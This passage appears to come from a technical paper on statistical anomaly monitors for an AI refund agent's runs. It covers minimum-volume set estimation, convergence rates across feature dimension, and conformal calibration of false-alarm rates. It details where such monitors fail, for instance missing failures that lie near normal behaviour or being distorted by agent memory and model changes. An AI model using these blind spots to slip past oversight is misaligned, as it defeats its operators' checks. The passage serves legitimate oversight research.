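The operator in the earlier example has 10,000 runs a month and enough reviewers for 100 false alarms, so it sets α = 0.99. With φ = 0.030, the rule picks the smallest rectangle that contains at least 96% of the log. The operator should therefore expect about 400 false alarms a month, and the theorem only rules out totals above about 690.

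Scott and Nowak correct for this with a damping factor ν between −1 and 1. The operator keeps the candidates with P̂(G) ≥ α − νφ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set has a true share of at least α − (1 + ν)φ, and its volume is at most that of the smallest candidate with a true share of at least α + (1 − ν)φ. Setting ν = 1 gives the original rule, and ν = 0 splits the error between share and volume. With ν = −1, the true share is at least α, as the operator wanted, but the set may be as large as the smallest candidate with a true share of at least α + 2φ.

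Scott and Nowak tried all three settings of ν on points from a round two-dimensional Gaussian, with α = 0.8 and regions built from the cells of a grid. With 10,000 points and a 15-by-15 grid, φ is about 0.09, so the region must contain about 71% of the sample for ν = 1, 80% for ν = 0 and 89% for ν = −1. The ideal disc that holds 71% of the distribution has an area 23% smaller than the disc that holds 80%, and the disc that holds 89% has an area 37% larger. In repeated trials with 100 to a million points, the sum of missing share and excess volume was lower for ν = 0 than for ν = 1.

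For the refund agent, ν = −1 is too demanding. With α = 0.99 and φ = 0.030, a rectangle would have to contain 102% of the log. At about 88,000 runs, φ falls to 0.01 and the condition can be met, but only by a region that contains every logged run, including any outliers. The bound on volume is informative only beyond 350,000 runs, when α + 2φ drops below 1. With α = 0.9, 10,000 runs are enough. The operator keeps rectangles that contain at least 93% of the log, and can be confident that the chosen one holds at least 90% of normal runs and is no larger than the smallest candidate that holds 96%. But the operator may then have to review up to 1,000 false alarms a month. If only the false-alarm rate matters, setting the threshold on held-out runs takes far less data.

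### Universal consistency

With a fixed class of rectangles, more data brings the region closer to the best rectangle. If the true minimum-volume set consists of two separate patches, no rectangle can match it, so the error never goes to zero. The class therefore has to grow as more data is logged, but slowly enough that φ still shrinks.

Scott and Nowak measure the error of a region G as

E(G) = (μ(G) − μ\*_α)₊ + (α − P(G))₊,

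where μ\*_α is the volume of the true minimum-volume set and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It adds the excess volume to the missing share. Their Theorem 9 takes a sequence of classes 𝒢₁, 𝒢₂, … and uses class k(n) for a log of n runs, with k(n) growing without limit. It requires that the best candidate's volume approach μ\*_α as k grows, that φ go to zero as n grows, and that the failure probabilities δ(n) have a finite sum. E(Ĝ) then goes to zero with probability 1, for every distribution P. Scott and Nowak call this strong universal consistency. The finite sum matters because Theorem 3 can fail at each n with probability δ(n). By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if these probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many failures occur, so from some n onward the guarantee always holds.

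Histograms are the simplest example. The operator rescales all d features to run from 0 to 1 and cuts the space into k^d equal cells with sides of length 1/k. The candidate regions are all possible unions of cells. To choose one without checking them all, the operator adds cells to the region, starting with those that contain the most logged runs, until the region contains the required share of the log.

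There are 2^(k^d) unions of cells, so ln |𝒢| = k^d ln 2, and the penalty is

φ = √[(k^d ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

This goes to zero if the number of cells grows more slowly than the number of runs (k^d = o(n)) and δ doesn't shrink too fast. If k also grows without limit, the cells can approximate a region of any shape. Both conditions on k hold, for example, if the number of cells is about √n.

With two features and 10,000 runs, this choice gives a 10-by-10 grid, which is coarse but usable. With ten features, the operator needs about a million runs just to cut every feature in half. With 768 features, it would need about 10⁴⁶² runs. The estimator is universally consistent in all three cases, because consistency doesn't require any particular rate of convergence.

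### Polonik's earlier results

Polonik (1997), in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes*, had already studied the rule without a tolerance (ν = 0), where the operator takes the smallest candidate that contains at least a share α of the log. Polonik's results are asymptotic, so they describe the limit as n grows and give no bound for a particular n. They also need conditions on P. For the volume to converge, the sample shares must converge to the true shares across the whole class, and the smallest volume must change continuously with α.

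An example shows why continuity matters. Suppose that 95% of the refund agent's runs are refunds, spread evenly between 3 and 5 calls, and 5% are exchanges, spread evenly between 11 and 13. (As before, the number of calls can take any real value.) The candidates are intervals, and α = 0.95. The best interval runs from 3 to 5 and has length 2. But in about half of all logs, however large, slightly fewer than 95% of runs are refunds. Without a tolerance, the interval must then stretch across the gap to include a few exchanges, and its length jumps to about 8. Scott and Nowak's original rule avoids the jump because its tolerance, which otherwise makes regions too small, lets it accept an interval with slightly less than 95% of the log.

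Under stronger conditions, Polonik proves that the estimated set itself converges to the best set in the class. The distance between the two sets is the probability of the points that belong to one but not the other. For the refund agent, this is the share of normal runs on which the estimated alarm and the ideal alarm would disagree. The convergence holds for a range of α at once. It requires a bounded density and, for each α, a unique best set that has probability exactly α.

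Scott and Nowak's error E can go to zero without this kind of agreement. With the uniform density from the earlier example, the intervals from 0 to 0.9 and from 0.1 to 1 both have zero error. An operator who re-estimated the region each month could alternate between them, and the decision to flag or accept would change for 20% of normal runs. Scott and Nowak show that this disagreement disappears in the limit if μ is a probability measure, P has a density, and the density has no plateau at the level γ_α.

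Polonik calls it crucial that the class contain all the density level sets. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clusters, if the operator allows only single intervals, the length of the estimated region converges to 11.2 instead of 7.7. Allowing unions of two intervals removes this excess, but Polonik notes that richer classes slow convergence and increase computation time.

### What consistency leaves open

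For a fixed class, Theorem 3 bounds the missing share for every n and every P. No comparable bound exists for how much larger the estimated region is than the true minimum-volume set. A small error in share can mean a large error in volume. Suppose that 98% of runs are spread evenly over a stretch of length 1 and the other 2% over a separate stretch of length 100. The smallest region that holds 97% of runs has length 0.99, and the smallest that holds 99% has length 51, so an error of two percentage points in share can change the length by a factor of about 50.

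Any bound on volume thus needs assumptions about P. Le Bars and Humbert (2025) also need them in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, which builds on Scott and Nowak's framework to study prediction intervals. Without such assumptions, they can show only that an interval calibrated on 10,000 observations to hold 95% is, with 95% confidence, no longer than the ideal interval for 96.4%. To bound the excess length, they have to assume that the ideal length doesn't change too abruptly with the share the interval must hold.

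Scott and Nowak's bound on the total error E at a given n has a similar restriction. It applies to a second rule, which chooses k automatically by balancing volume against the penalty. The bound requires P to have a density and, at every level, a minimum-volume set whose probability is exactly that level. It also contains a factor of 1 + 1/γ_α, which can be as large as 1 + 1/(1 − α) when μ is a probability measure. For α = 0.99, that is 101.

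Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the runs that need oversight fall outside the estimated region. A consistent estimator approaches the minimum-volume set, so if a refund to the wrong card lies inside that set, a longer log won't help detect it.

### Dependent runs and changing agents

All the sample sizes above assume that runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The proof of Theorem 3 uses independence only to determine the size of φ, so the argument still works when runs depend on each other, but with a different φ. Polonik similarly remarks that his own proofs use independence only through the behavior of the sample shares.

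That φ may be much larger. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (2010) proves that, for any class with a finite VC dimension, the largest gap between sample shares and true shares still goes to zero if the runs come from a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means the statistics of the process don't change over time, and ergodic means averages over one long history match the true probabilities. But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no bound on its speed holds for all such processes. The estimated region can therefore still approach the true one when runs are dependent, but the sample sizes in the table may not be enough.

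The refund agent's runs are unlikely to be independent, partly because some come from the same customers. If its 10,000 runs come from 500 customers with 20 runs each, and each customer always makes the same kind of request, the log contains only 500 independent observations. For a million rectangles, φ then rises from 0.03 to 0.13. Even if the correlation between two runs of the same customer is only 0.1 for a given rectangle, the sample share varies about as much as it would with 3,450 independent runs.

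Runs can also share a cause. If the shop recalls a kettle, several hundred customers may return it in the same week. The log then has a dense cluster of nearly identical runs, and the estimated region will probably include them even though such runs are rare in other months. More runs from the same week wouldn't correct this, but logs from other months would.

Memory links runs more directly, because many agents write notes that they read in later runs. Suppose the refund agent once sent a replacement to an old address and made a note to check addresses. Every later run then includes an extra call. If the operator wipes the memory each night, and nothing else links the days, a month's log consists of 30 independent blocks of about 330 runs. In the worst case, where one note determines a whole day's behavior, n is effectively 30 and φ is 0.54. If the operator never wipes the memory, the log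 comes from an agent with one particular history, and a second copy that starts with an empty memory may have a different normal region.

Statisticians have adapted the method to some kinds of dependent data. *Complexity-penalized estimation of minimum volume sets for dependent data* (Di and Kolaczyk, 2010) extends Scott and Nowak's approach to time series such as Internet traffic. For a large class of processes, the penalty needs only one extra parameter for the strength of the dependence, which Di and Kolaczyk choose by analyzing subsamples of the data. *Generalization bounds for minimum volume set estimation based on Markovian data* (Bertail, Ciołek and Clémençon, 2018) considers Markov chains that restart from time to time, so that what follows doesn't depend on what came before. Its bounds depend on the complexity of the class and on how long the stretches between restarts tend to be.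 Wiping an agent's memory every night would be such a restart, but a permanent note is harder to deal with because its influence never fades.

Weaker assumptions are enough to control the false-alarm rate. If the threshold is set on held-out runs, the runs need only be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. But this doesn't control the size of the region. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) finds that all known volume guarantees for standard methods of this kind need stronger assumptions than exchangeability.

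The assumption of one fixed distribution conflicts with the need for a long log. If the provider replaces the underlying model halfway through the log, the estimate approaches the minimum-volume set of a mixture of the old and new agents, which may not fit either agent. At 10,000 runs a month, it takes almost three years to collect the 350,000 runs that guarantee a share of α − 0.01 for a million rectangles. Few operators will keep the same model, tools and shop policy for that long.

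## Rates of convergence and the cost of dimension

The log can hold only so many runs, so the operator needs to know how quickly the error in the estimated region shrinks as the number of runs n grows. This speed is called the rate of convergence. For minimum-volume sets, it depends mainly on d, the number of features.

### Why the boundary determines the rate

Scott and Nowak derive a convergence rate for features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, taking μ to be ordinary volume. Their error E is the excess volume plus the missing share. If failures follow μ, the excess volume is the loss in detection rate compared with the ideal region, and the missing share is the rise in the false-alarm rate above 1 − α. An error of 0.1 then means that this loss and this rise add up to ten percentage points.

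The density must be bounded, and the boundary of the minimum-volume set must not be too jagged. The box-counting condition makes the second requirement precise. If the space is divided into m^d equal cells with sides of length 1/m, the boundary must pass through at most c·m^(d−1) of them, for some constant c and every m. For example, a circle of radius 0.3 passes through about 24 of the 100 cells in a 10-by-10 grid, and about 240 of the 10,000 cells in a 100-by-100 grid. A curve with wiggles at every scale would pass through more.

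Suppose the estimated region is a union of cells. With enough runs, the operator can correctly classify a cell that lies wholly inside or wholly outside the true set. A boundary cell is partly inside and partly outside, so either classification is wrong for part of it. There are at most c·m^(d−1) boundary cells, each with volume 1/m^d, so their total volume is at most c/m. To cut this error by a factor of ten, the operator must make the cells ten times narrower, which multiplies their number by 10^d.

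The log limits how narrow the cells can be. To tell a well-filled cell from a nearly empty one, the operator needs on the order of log n runs per cell, where the logarithm covers the risk of misjudging one cell among many. So m^d can be at most about n / log n, and the error 1/m is then about

(log n / n)^(1/d).

Scott and Nowak prove this rate for d ≥ 2 and give n^(−1/d) as the best possible rate under these assumptions, so a better method could remove only the logarithm. The equal-cell histogram has a weaker error guarantee of about n^(−1/(d+2)), which comes from balancing 1/k against a penalty that grows with the total number of cells. Scott and Nowak get the faster rate with decision trees that keep halving cells only where this helps, so most of the small cells lie along the boundary.

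### The number of runs

Without the constants and the logarithm, an error of 0.1 requires 10^d runs.

| Features d | Runs for an error of 0.1 | Time to collect them at 10,000 a month | Error with 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | less than a day | 0.01 |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 10 months | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 83,000 years | 0.40 |
| 768 | 10⁷⁶⁸ | about 10⁷⁶³ years | 0.99 |

Including the logarithm raises the first three run counts to about 650, 1.4 million and 2.6 × 10¹¹. Without it, the refund operator's 10,000 runs are enough for at most four features. An error of 0.1 is also large for an operator who wants 1% false alarms, since the actual rate could be as high as 11%. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 100^d runs, which is 10,000 for two features and 100 million for four.

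These numbers apply to the hardest distribution that meets the assumptions, and the refund agent's may be much easier. If the density is at most c₁, any region that holds a share α of runs has a volume of at least α/c₁. With a fixed c₁, normal runs therefore fill at least a fixed share of the space, however many features there are. Under Premise 1, however, normal runs concentrate in a region that is small compared with the space. If they do, even a crude region around them may have little excess volume, and further assumptions may reduce the number of runs needed.

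### Smooth densities with clear edges

One approach, called a plug-in estimator, is to estimate the density and keep the points where the estimate exceeds the level γ. A common way to estimate the density is to place a small bump on every logged run and average the bumps. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, derive the best possible rates for this approach from two properties of the density.

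The smoothness β describes how well a polynomial approximates the density near a point where the density is close to γ. The approximation error can grow no faster than the distance from that point, raised to the power β. With β = 1, the density can have kinks but no jumps, and larger values require more derivatives.

The margin exponent κ measures how sharply the density crosses the level γ at the edge of the region. By assumption, the points whose density differs from γ by less than ε, excluding those exactly at γ, occupy a volume of at most a constant times ε^κ. If the density crosses γ with a nonzero slope, then κ = 1. If it stays near γ over a wide area, κ is smaller, and tiny errors in the estimated density can move the estimated edge a long way.

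Rigollet and Vert measure the error in two ways. The symmetric difference is the volume of all points on which the estimated alarm and the ideal alarm disagree. The excess-mass error weights each of these points by the gap between its density and γ, so a mistake about a borderline point costs almost nothing. Up to a constant factor, it is the increase in the overall error that Steinwart and colleagues use. Ignoring logarithms, the two rates are

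- n^(−(1+κ)β/(2β+d)) for the excess-mass error;
- n^(−κβ/(2β+d)) for the symmetric difference.

With ten features and β = κ = 1, it takes about a million runs to reduce the excess-mass error to 0.1, and about 10¹² to reduce the symmetric difference to 0.1. An operator who only wants the alarm to make few mistakes therefore needs far less data than one who wants it to agree with the ideal alarm on borderline runs. But even a million runs is a hundred times as many as the refund agent's log contains.

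Greater smoothness can offset dimension. With β = 5 and κ = 1, the excess-mass error for ten features shrinks like n^(−1/2), the rate for a simple average, and ignoring constants, 100 runs would be enough. For 768 features, the same rate requires β = 384. No operator could confirm from a log that a density has hundreds of derivatives. Tool-call features such as the number of calls are also discrete, so their densities aren't smooth at all.

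Rigollet and Vert also show that the density estimate has to be accurate only near the level γ. Elsewhere, the operator only needs to know whether the density is above or below γ. The benefit is limited at α = 0.99, because the edge of the region then lies where runs are sparse. Of 10,000 logged runs, only about 100 fall outside the region, and the operator has to use these to locate the edge in every direction.

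### Few relevant features

Scott and Nowak call a feature relevant if the density changes as that feature varies from 0 to 1 with the others held fixed. If only d′ of the d features are relevant, and d′ is at least 2, the rate becomes (log n / n)^(1/d′). Their tree method achieves this rate and does not need d′ or the list of relevant features as input. If two of ten features are relevant, the number of runs needed for an error of 0.1 drops from 10¹⁰ to 100.

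Irrelevance in this sense is a strong condition, because the feature must be spread evenly over its whole range whatever the values of the other features. The hour of the day would qualify if customers returned goods evenly around the clock for every kind of refund. The currency of the refund would not qualify if it is nearly always the same, because its density is then concentrated on one value. Coordinates of a text embedding are also unlikely to qualify, since they tend to cluster around typical values and vary together.

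Dropping features by hand would also reduce d, but it can remove the feature that would have revealed a failure. Scott and Nowak also describe their algorithms as practical only in low dimensions, so the theorem wouldn't provide a usable method for the embedding even if most coordinates were irrelevant.

### Runs near a low-dimensional surface

The 768 coordinates of an embedding don't vary freely. If ordinary runs lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, the surface's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension d₀, may matter more than d. A winding thread in a room has d₀ = 1, even though each point on it has three coordinates.

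*Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* (Jiang, 2017) proves a rate of this kind for DBSCAN, a widely used clustering algorithm. A logged run is a core point if enough other runs lie within a given radius of it. DBSCAN joins core points that are within that radius of each other, and the resulting clusters approximate the separate pieces of a density level set. Jiang measures the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set.

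If the density falls off in proportion to the distance from the region's edge, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)) in the full space and n^(−1/(2+d₀)) on a smooth surface. We can tune the algorithm's settings from the data without knowing d₀. Ignoring constants again, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10⁷⁷⁰ runs for d = 768, but a million for d₀ = 4.

Measured intrinsic dimensions are far below 768, but most are well above 4. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) took biomedical texts from PubMed, had a language model write 3,000 variations of a text, and embedded the variations. With GPT-2 and embeddings of 768 numbers, the estimated intrinsic dimension reached about 20 when the model's word choices were more random. It ranged from 10 to 21 for a Mistral model and from 4 to 32 for a small Llama model. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*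 (2025) found values from 5 to 38 inside models whose internal representations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

At d₀ = 20, Jiang's rate implies 10²² runs for an error of 0.1, which is far fewer than 10⁷⁷⁰ but still more than any operator could collect. The figure of 20 also describes variations of a single text. A refund agent's log covers many products, customers and complaints, so its d₀ could be higher, though tool calls follow fixed formats and may vary less than prose. An operator would have to measure d₀ on its own log.

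Estimating the intrinsic dimension is easier than estimating the region. According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), the chance of getting the dimension wrong can fall exponentially with n if the surface is well behaved. But *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that intrinsic dimension is a property of the underlying support, not of a finite dataset. A one-dimensional curve that winds enough can pass through every point in any finite log, so the estimate depends on how much the surface is allowed to bend. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) notes that estimates for text also change with the choice of embedding.

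A surface has zero volume in 768 dimensions, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness does in three, so the operator can't use ordinary volume to compare the sizes of regions on it and has to measure area along the surface instead. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) does this for sets that needn't be smooth surfaces, including sets of sparse vectors, whose entries are mostly zero. For example, if the features count the calls to each of 100 tools and no run uses more than three different tools, the runs lie on many three-dimensional pieces that meet at sharp corners, and d₀ is 3 instead of 100.

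*Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo, 2012) estimates the support using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two runs, and needs neither a density nor a surface. The kernel represents each run as a vector of length 1 in a much larger space. To test a new run, the method projects its vector onto the space spanned by the vectors of the logged runs, leaving out directions in which the log has too little data to be reliable. The squared length of the projection is 1 if the vector lies entirely in that space and lower if part of it lies outside. The alarm goes off when the squared length falls below a threshold close to 1.

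Kernel-based support estimation works only if the kernel can separate the support from every point outside it. De Vito and colleagues prove that the Abel kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), can do this for every closed set, and that the popular Gaussian kernel, which squares the distance, fails for some. With a suitable kernel and a bounded space, the estimated support approaches the true one for every distribution.

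De Vito and colleagues' finite-sample rate applies to the score, not the region. At best it approaches n^(−1/3) for any d, but this requires further assumptions about how the distribution relates to the kernel. If the score falls only slowly from 1, a small error in the score can also produce a large error in the region. Their method still estimates the support, with a threshold low enough to accept every logged run, including stray ones.

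### Dependence between neighboring steps

Runs can have a simple structure even when they fill the whole space. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) shows that estimating a density can take fewer samples when each feature depends directly on only a few others. An example is a run of 15 steps, each described by one number, where each step depends on the rest of the run only through the steps immediately before and after it.

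The rate then depends on a number r, the "graph resilience". For a chain of steps, r is the number of rounds needed to remove every step when each round removes one step from every connected piece. In a chain of 15, removing the middle step leaves two chains of seven. The second round leaves four chains of three, the third leaves eight single steps, and the fourth removes those, so r = 4. For longer chains, r grows only logarithmically with length.

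For a density with bounded slopes, the density estimate's error shrinks like n^(−1/(r+2)) instead of n^(−1/(d+2)). In the example, an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁶ runs instead of 10¹⁷. The estimated region's excess-mass error shrinks at least as fast, because a plug-in estimator can misclassify a point only if its density estimate there is off by at least the gap between the true density and γ. The excess-mass error is therefore at most the total error in the density estimate.

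Such comparisons leave out large factors. When Vandermeulen and colleagues include those that depend on d and r, the two run counts rise to about 10¹⁰ and 4 × 10³⁴. *CINDES* (2025) similarly reports that neural network density estimates can converge faster if the density breaks up into low-dimensional parts, such as d − 1 components of two features each.

An agent's language model reads the whole conversation before each step. In the kettle-and-clock run, the last tool call has to name the items the customer asked at the start to return, and the call just before it doesn't determine which items those are. The assumption that each step depends only on neighboring steps therefore fits this agent poorly, though it may fit coarser features of a run, such as which tool the agent calls at each step.

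### Settling for a simple region

The operator can also look for the best region of a simple shape instead of the exact minimum-volume set. One example is the smallest box that contains all logged runs, which is found by recording the lowest and highest value of each feature. A new run falls outside this box only if it sets a new high or low in at least one feature. Among n + 1 runs in random order, at most 2d can have the sole highest or lowest value in any of the d features, so the chance that the newest run is one of them is at most 2d/(n + 1). With 10,000 logged runs, this bound is 0.2% for ten features and 15% for 768.

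Higher dimension slows convergence much less for a box, because a box has only 2d numbers to estimate. But the box can be far larger than the minimum-volume set, especially if features vary together. If the number of calls and the refund amount always rise together, normal runs lie along the diagonal of the box, and the other two corners are empty.

In their work on high-dimensional confidence sets, Gao and colleagues compare the volume of a region that holds a share α of normal runs with that of the smallest ball that holds a share α + s. The number of runs needed is on the order of d²/s² for any distribution, where d is the number of features. With s = 0.1 and constants dropped, that is 10,000 runs for ten features and 59 million for 768. At α = 0.99, s has to be below 0.01, which raises these numbers to more than 1 million and more than 5.9 billion. These logs are large, but the number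 of runs grows with the square of d, not exponentially.

Computation is a separate obstacle. The center of the smallest ball can depend on a handful of runs near its edge, so a few outliers can hide it. The average of the runs inside is much easier to estimate and is a good substitute for the center if the runs vary about equally in all directions. Gao and colleagues' algorithm creates this situation artificially:

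1. For every pair of logged runs, it draws a ball around one that reaches to the other, and discards balls that contain too few runs.
2. For each remaining ball, it finds the directions in which the runs inside vary unusually strongly, and shrinks the space by a factor of √d in those directions.
3. It finds a small ball around an estimated average in the shrunken space, then undoes the shrinking, which stretches the ball into an ellipsoid.
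4. It returns the smallest ellipsoid found.

The stretching in the third step adds volume, but the runs inside a ball have limited total variance, so at most about d^(2/3) directions can require stretching. The ellipsoid's volume is therefore within a factor of exp(Õ(d^(2/3))) of the best ball's, where Õ omits constants and logarithms. If the runs inside the best ball vary equally in all directions, the algorithm can return a ball instead of an ellipsoid, and the factor falls to about exp(√d).

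In general, however, insisting on a ball makes the task harder. Gao and colleagues prove that for any fixed ε > 0, finding a ball whose radius is within a factor of 1 + d^(−ε) of the smallest possible is NP-hard. Their proof turns a network into a set of points, one for each node, so that linked nodes are slightly closer together than unlinked ones. A ball of a certain radius then contains k points only if the network has k nodes that are all linked to each other, and finding such a group is known to be NP-hard. If a further conjecture about networks is true, the task stays hard even when the ball needs to hold only a fixed fraction of the required share.

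These results concern the worst case, and an agent's log is unlikely to encode a hard network problem. The operator also has no reason to require the region to be a ball. The amount of space the ellipsoid wrongly accepts matters more in practice.

### When extra volume matters

Gao and colleagues' guarantee is much looser in volume than in radius. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the region is like a ball whose radius is too large by a factor of 1 + d^(−1/3), or 11% at d = 768. Volume grows with the 768th power of the radius, so the ball's volume is too large by a factor of 1.11⁷⁶⁸, which is about e⁸⁰, or more than 10³⁴.

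The proven guarantee is weaker still at this dimension. The published bound contains a factor of exp(d^(2/3) ln d), which is e⁵⁵⁷ at d = 768. Centering the ball on a logged run at worst doubles the radius, which multiplies the volume by only e⁵³². The algorithm's advantage is therefore proved for very large d but not for an embedding of this size.

Whether a factor of e⁸⁰ does any harm depends on where the failures are. Suppose they are spread evenly over a ball with twice the radius of the normal ball. Then only one in 10²³¹ failures falls inside the normal ball, and one in 10¹⁹⁷ falls inside a ball with an 11% larger radius. Both fractions are so small that an alarm set at either boundary would, in practice, catch every failure.

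Failures just outside the normal region are easy to miss if the region's radius is overestimated. Suppose normal runs follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and failures follow a Gaussian with the same center and a 10% larger standard deviation. The smallest ball that holds 99% of normal runs has a radius of 29.4, and an alarm that triggers outside it detects 92% of failures. If the radius is 11% larger, the alarm detects only 0.4%.

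The refund agent could plausibly fail this close to normal behavior. If a run's embedding is the average of its calls' embeddings, then in a run of forty calls, replacing an ordinary call with an odd one two radii away moves the run by only 5% of a radius, well within the 11% margin.

In the Gaussian example, the operator could repair the region by shrinking the ball until it excludes 1% of held-out normal runs. This works because the estimated ball has the right center and shape. If the region is too large because it is an ellipsoid stretched in the wrong directions, shrinking it until it excludes 1% of those runs leaves it too long in some directions and too short in others.

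In *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, Gao, Shan and colleagues therefore compare their regions with the best ellipsoid. Their new guarantee depends on the ratio B of that ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest, and on a parameter g between 0 and 1. The region's average width can exceed the best ellipsoid's by a factor of about (4B)^(2g), and the share of runs left outside can grow from 1 − α to a constant times (1 − α)/g. For B = 10 and g = 0.1, the region can be about twice as wide on average, and a target false-alarm rate of 1% can become 10% times that constant.

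If normal runs lie near a low-dimensional surface, the best ellipsoid is extremely thin in most directions, so B is huge. As B grows without limit, any useful approximation of the volume becomes NP-hard in the worst case. An operator therefore can't simply combine the benefits of a low intrinsic dimension with those of a simple shape.

The same algorithm can recover a flat surface directly, but the guarantee is modest. If nearly all runs lie extremely close to a flat surface of dimension (1 − 8g)d, the algorithm finds one of dimension at most (1 − g)d that is close to most runs. For a 20-dimensional surface in an embedding with 768 coordinates, this guarantees only that the surface found has at most 674 dimensions. Standard methods may do much better on ordinary data, though no known theorem ensures this for every distribution.

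### Whether 10,000 runs are enough

Premise 2 holds for the map with two features. At the worst-case rate, 10,000 runs reduce the error to around 0.01, ignoring constants, and the operator only has to assume that the region has a reasonably regular boundary. At around five features, the log becomes too short to reach an error of 0.1, and at ten it is too short by a factor of a million.

Premise 2 fails for the 768-number embedding if the goal is to estimate the minimum-volume set itself. The intrinsic dimension would have to be about 4 or less for a log of realistic size to come close to being enough, and the measured values for text are mostly between 5 and 40. A simple shape makes estimation feasible for ten features, and perhaps a few dozen, if the operator accepts an error of several percentage points in the share.

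An operator with 10,000 runs has to either describe runs with a handful of features or fix the region's shape in advance. With few features, the estimated region can be close to the best one, but a refund to the wrong card may look normal because no feature records the card. Fixing the shape lets the operator use many features, including the card, but the region may be loose enough to accept the refund anyway.

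## Setting the false-alarm rate and keeping it valid as the agent changes

An operator can control the false-alarm rate even with a poor estimate of the minimum-volume set. The operator holds out some normal runs, scores them, and sets the threshold so that few of the scores exceed it. This method, called conformal calibration, works with any score, such as a density estimate or the distance to the nearest logged run.

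### Calibrating on held-out runs

The operator splits the log in two. One part serves to fit the scoring rule. The other part, n calibration runs, serves only to set the threshold. For each new run, the operator computes a conformal p-value,

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and flags the run if p ≤ 1 − α. With n = 999 and α = 0.99, the alarm goes off when at most nine calibration runs score as high as the new one.

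To see why this works, suppose the new run is normal and exchangeable with the calibration runs. Each of the n + 1 runs has a rank, which is the number of runs that score at least as high as it does, counting itself. The new run's p-value is its rank divided by n + 1. At most k runs can have a rank of k or less, because the lowest-scoring of these runs has a rank at least equal to their number. By exchangeability, the new run is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the chance that its rank is k or less is at most k/(n + 1). Taking k as the largest whole number up to (1 − α)(n + 1) gives a false-alarm probability of at most 1 − α.

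The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for any number of features. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration runs is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm set to a 1% rate needs at least 99 runs, whether there are 2 features or 768, and would never go off with fewer.

The operator must not fit the scoring rule on the calibration runs. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest logged run, as in Devroye and Wise's method. Every logged run is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold set on those same runs would be zero, and almost every new run would exceed it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) also rules out several popular detectors, such as ECOD, because their scoring rules don't stay fixed after training.

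The proof also says nothing about runs that need oversight, so an alarm with a valid 1% rate can still miss every failure.

### How much the rate varies between operators

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but each operator has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that an operator with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as that set is in use.

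With 99 calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm goes off when a new run scores higher than all 99. An operator's actual false-alarm rate exceeds x only if none of the 99 scores falls in the top fraction x of normal scores, which has probability (1 − x)⁹⁹. The actual rate is therefore above 1% for 37% of operators and above 3% for 5% of them. It varies less between operators when calibration sets are larger. In general, for n calibration runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the kth lowest calibration score, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1). If k is a whole number and scores have no ties, the share of normal runs that don't set off the alarm follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

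| Calibration runs | A new run triggers the alarm if it outscores | Standard deviation of the actual rate | Rate that one operator in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | the highest calibration score | 1.0 points | 3.0% |
| 999 | the 10th highest | 0.3 points | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | the 100th highest | 0.1 points | 1.2% |

At 10,000 runs a month, an operator with 99 calibration runs could thus face 300 false alarms a month instead of 100.

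Some operators will want to limit the actual false-alarm rate of their own alarm, not just the average rate. With 299 calibration runs, an operator who flags only runs that score higher than all of them can be 95% confident that the actual rate is at most 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This strict threshold lowers the average rate to a third of 1%, so the alarm also catches fewer failures. Bates and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to all thresholds at once, again with some loss of detection.

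### Alarms that check every step

An alarm that can stop an agent partway has to check it repeatedly. If the alarm has a 1% chance of going off at each of 100 independent steps in a normal run, the run finishes without an alarm with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the alarm flags about 63% of normal runs. Steps in a real run depend on each other, which usually lowers this figure, but the operator doesn't know by how much.

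One remedy is to set the false-alarm rate at each step to 0.01%, which keeps the rate for a 100-step run to at most 1%. That takes 9,999 calibration runs. Another remedy needs fewer runs. It takes the highest score from each calibration run and uses these scores to set the threshold. The alarm goes off during a new run exactly when that run's highest score passes the threshold. The proof then applies to whole runs, so 99 calibration runs are enough, however the steps depend on each other.

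The resulting 1% is an average over runs of all lengths, and long runs have more chances to reach a high score. If half of the runs have 3 steps, half have 40, and each step is independent and equally likely to get a high score, the alarm flags about 0.14% of the short runs and 1.9% of the long ones.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared the two kinds of calibration on data from simulated aircraft engines. Its monitor is designed for a language-model agent that orders maintenance. The monitor checks each prediction of an engine's remaining life against earlier ones, since remaining life can't rise and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. It refers implausible predictions to a human planner and doesn't use them to check later ones, so one rejection can lead to a series of others. Consecutive predictions are also far from independent,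 because they share 29 of their 30 cycles of sensor readings.

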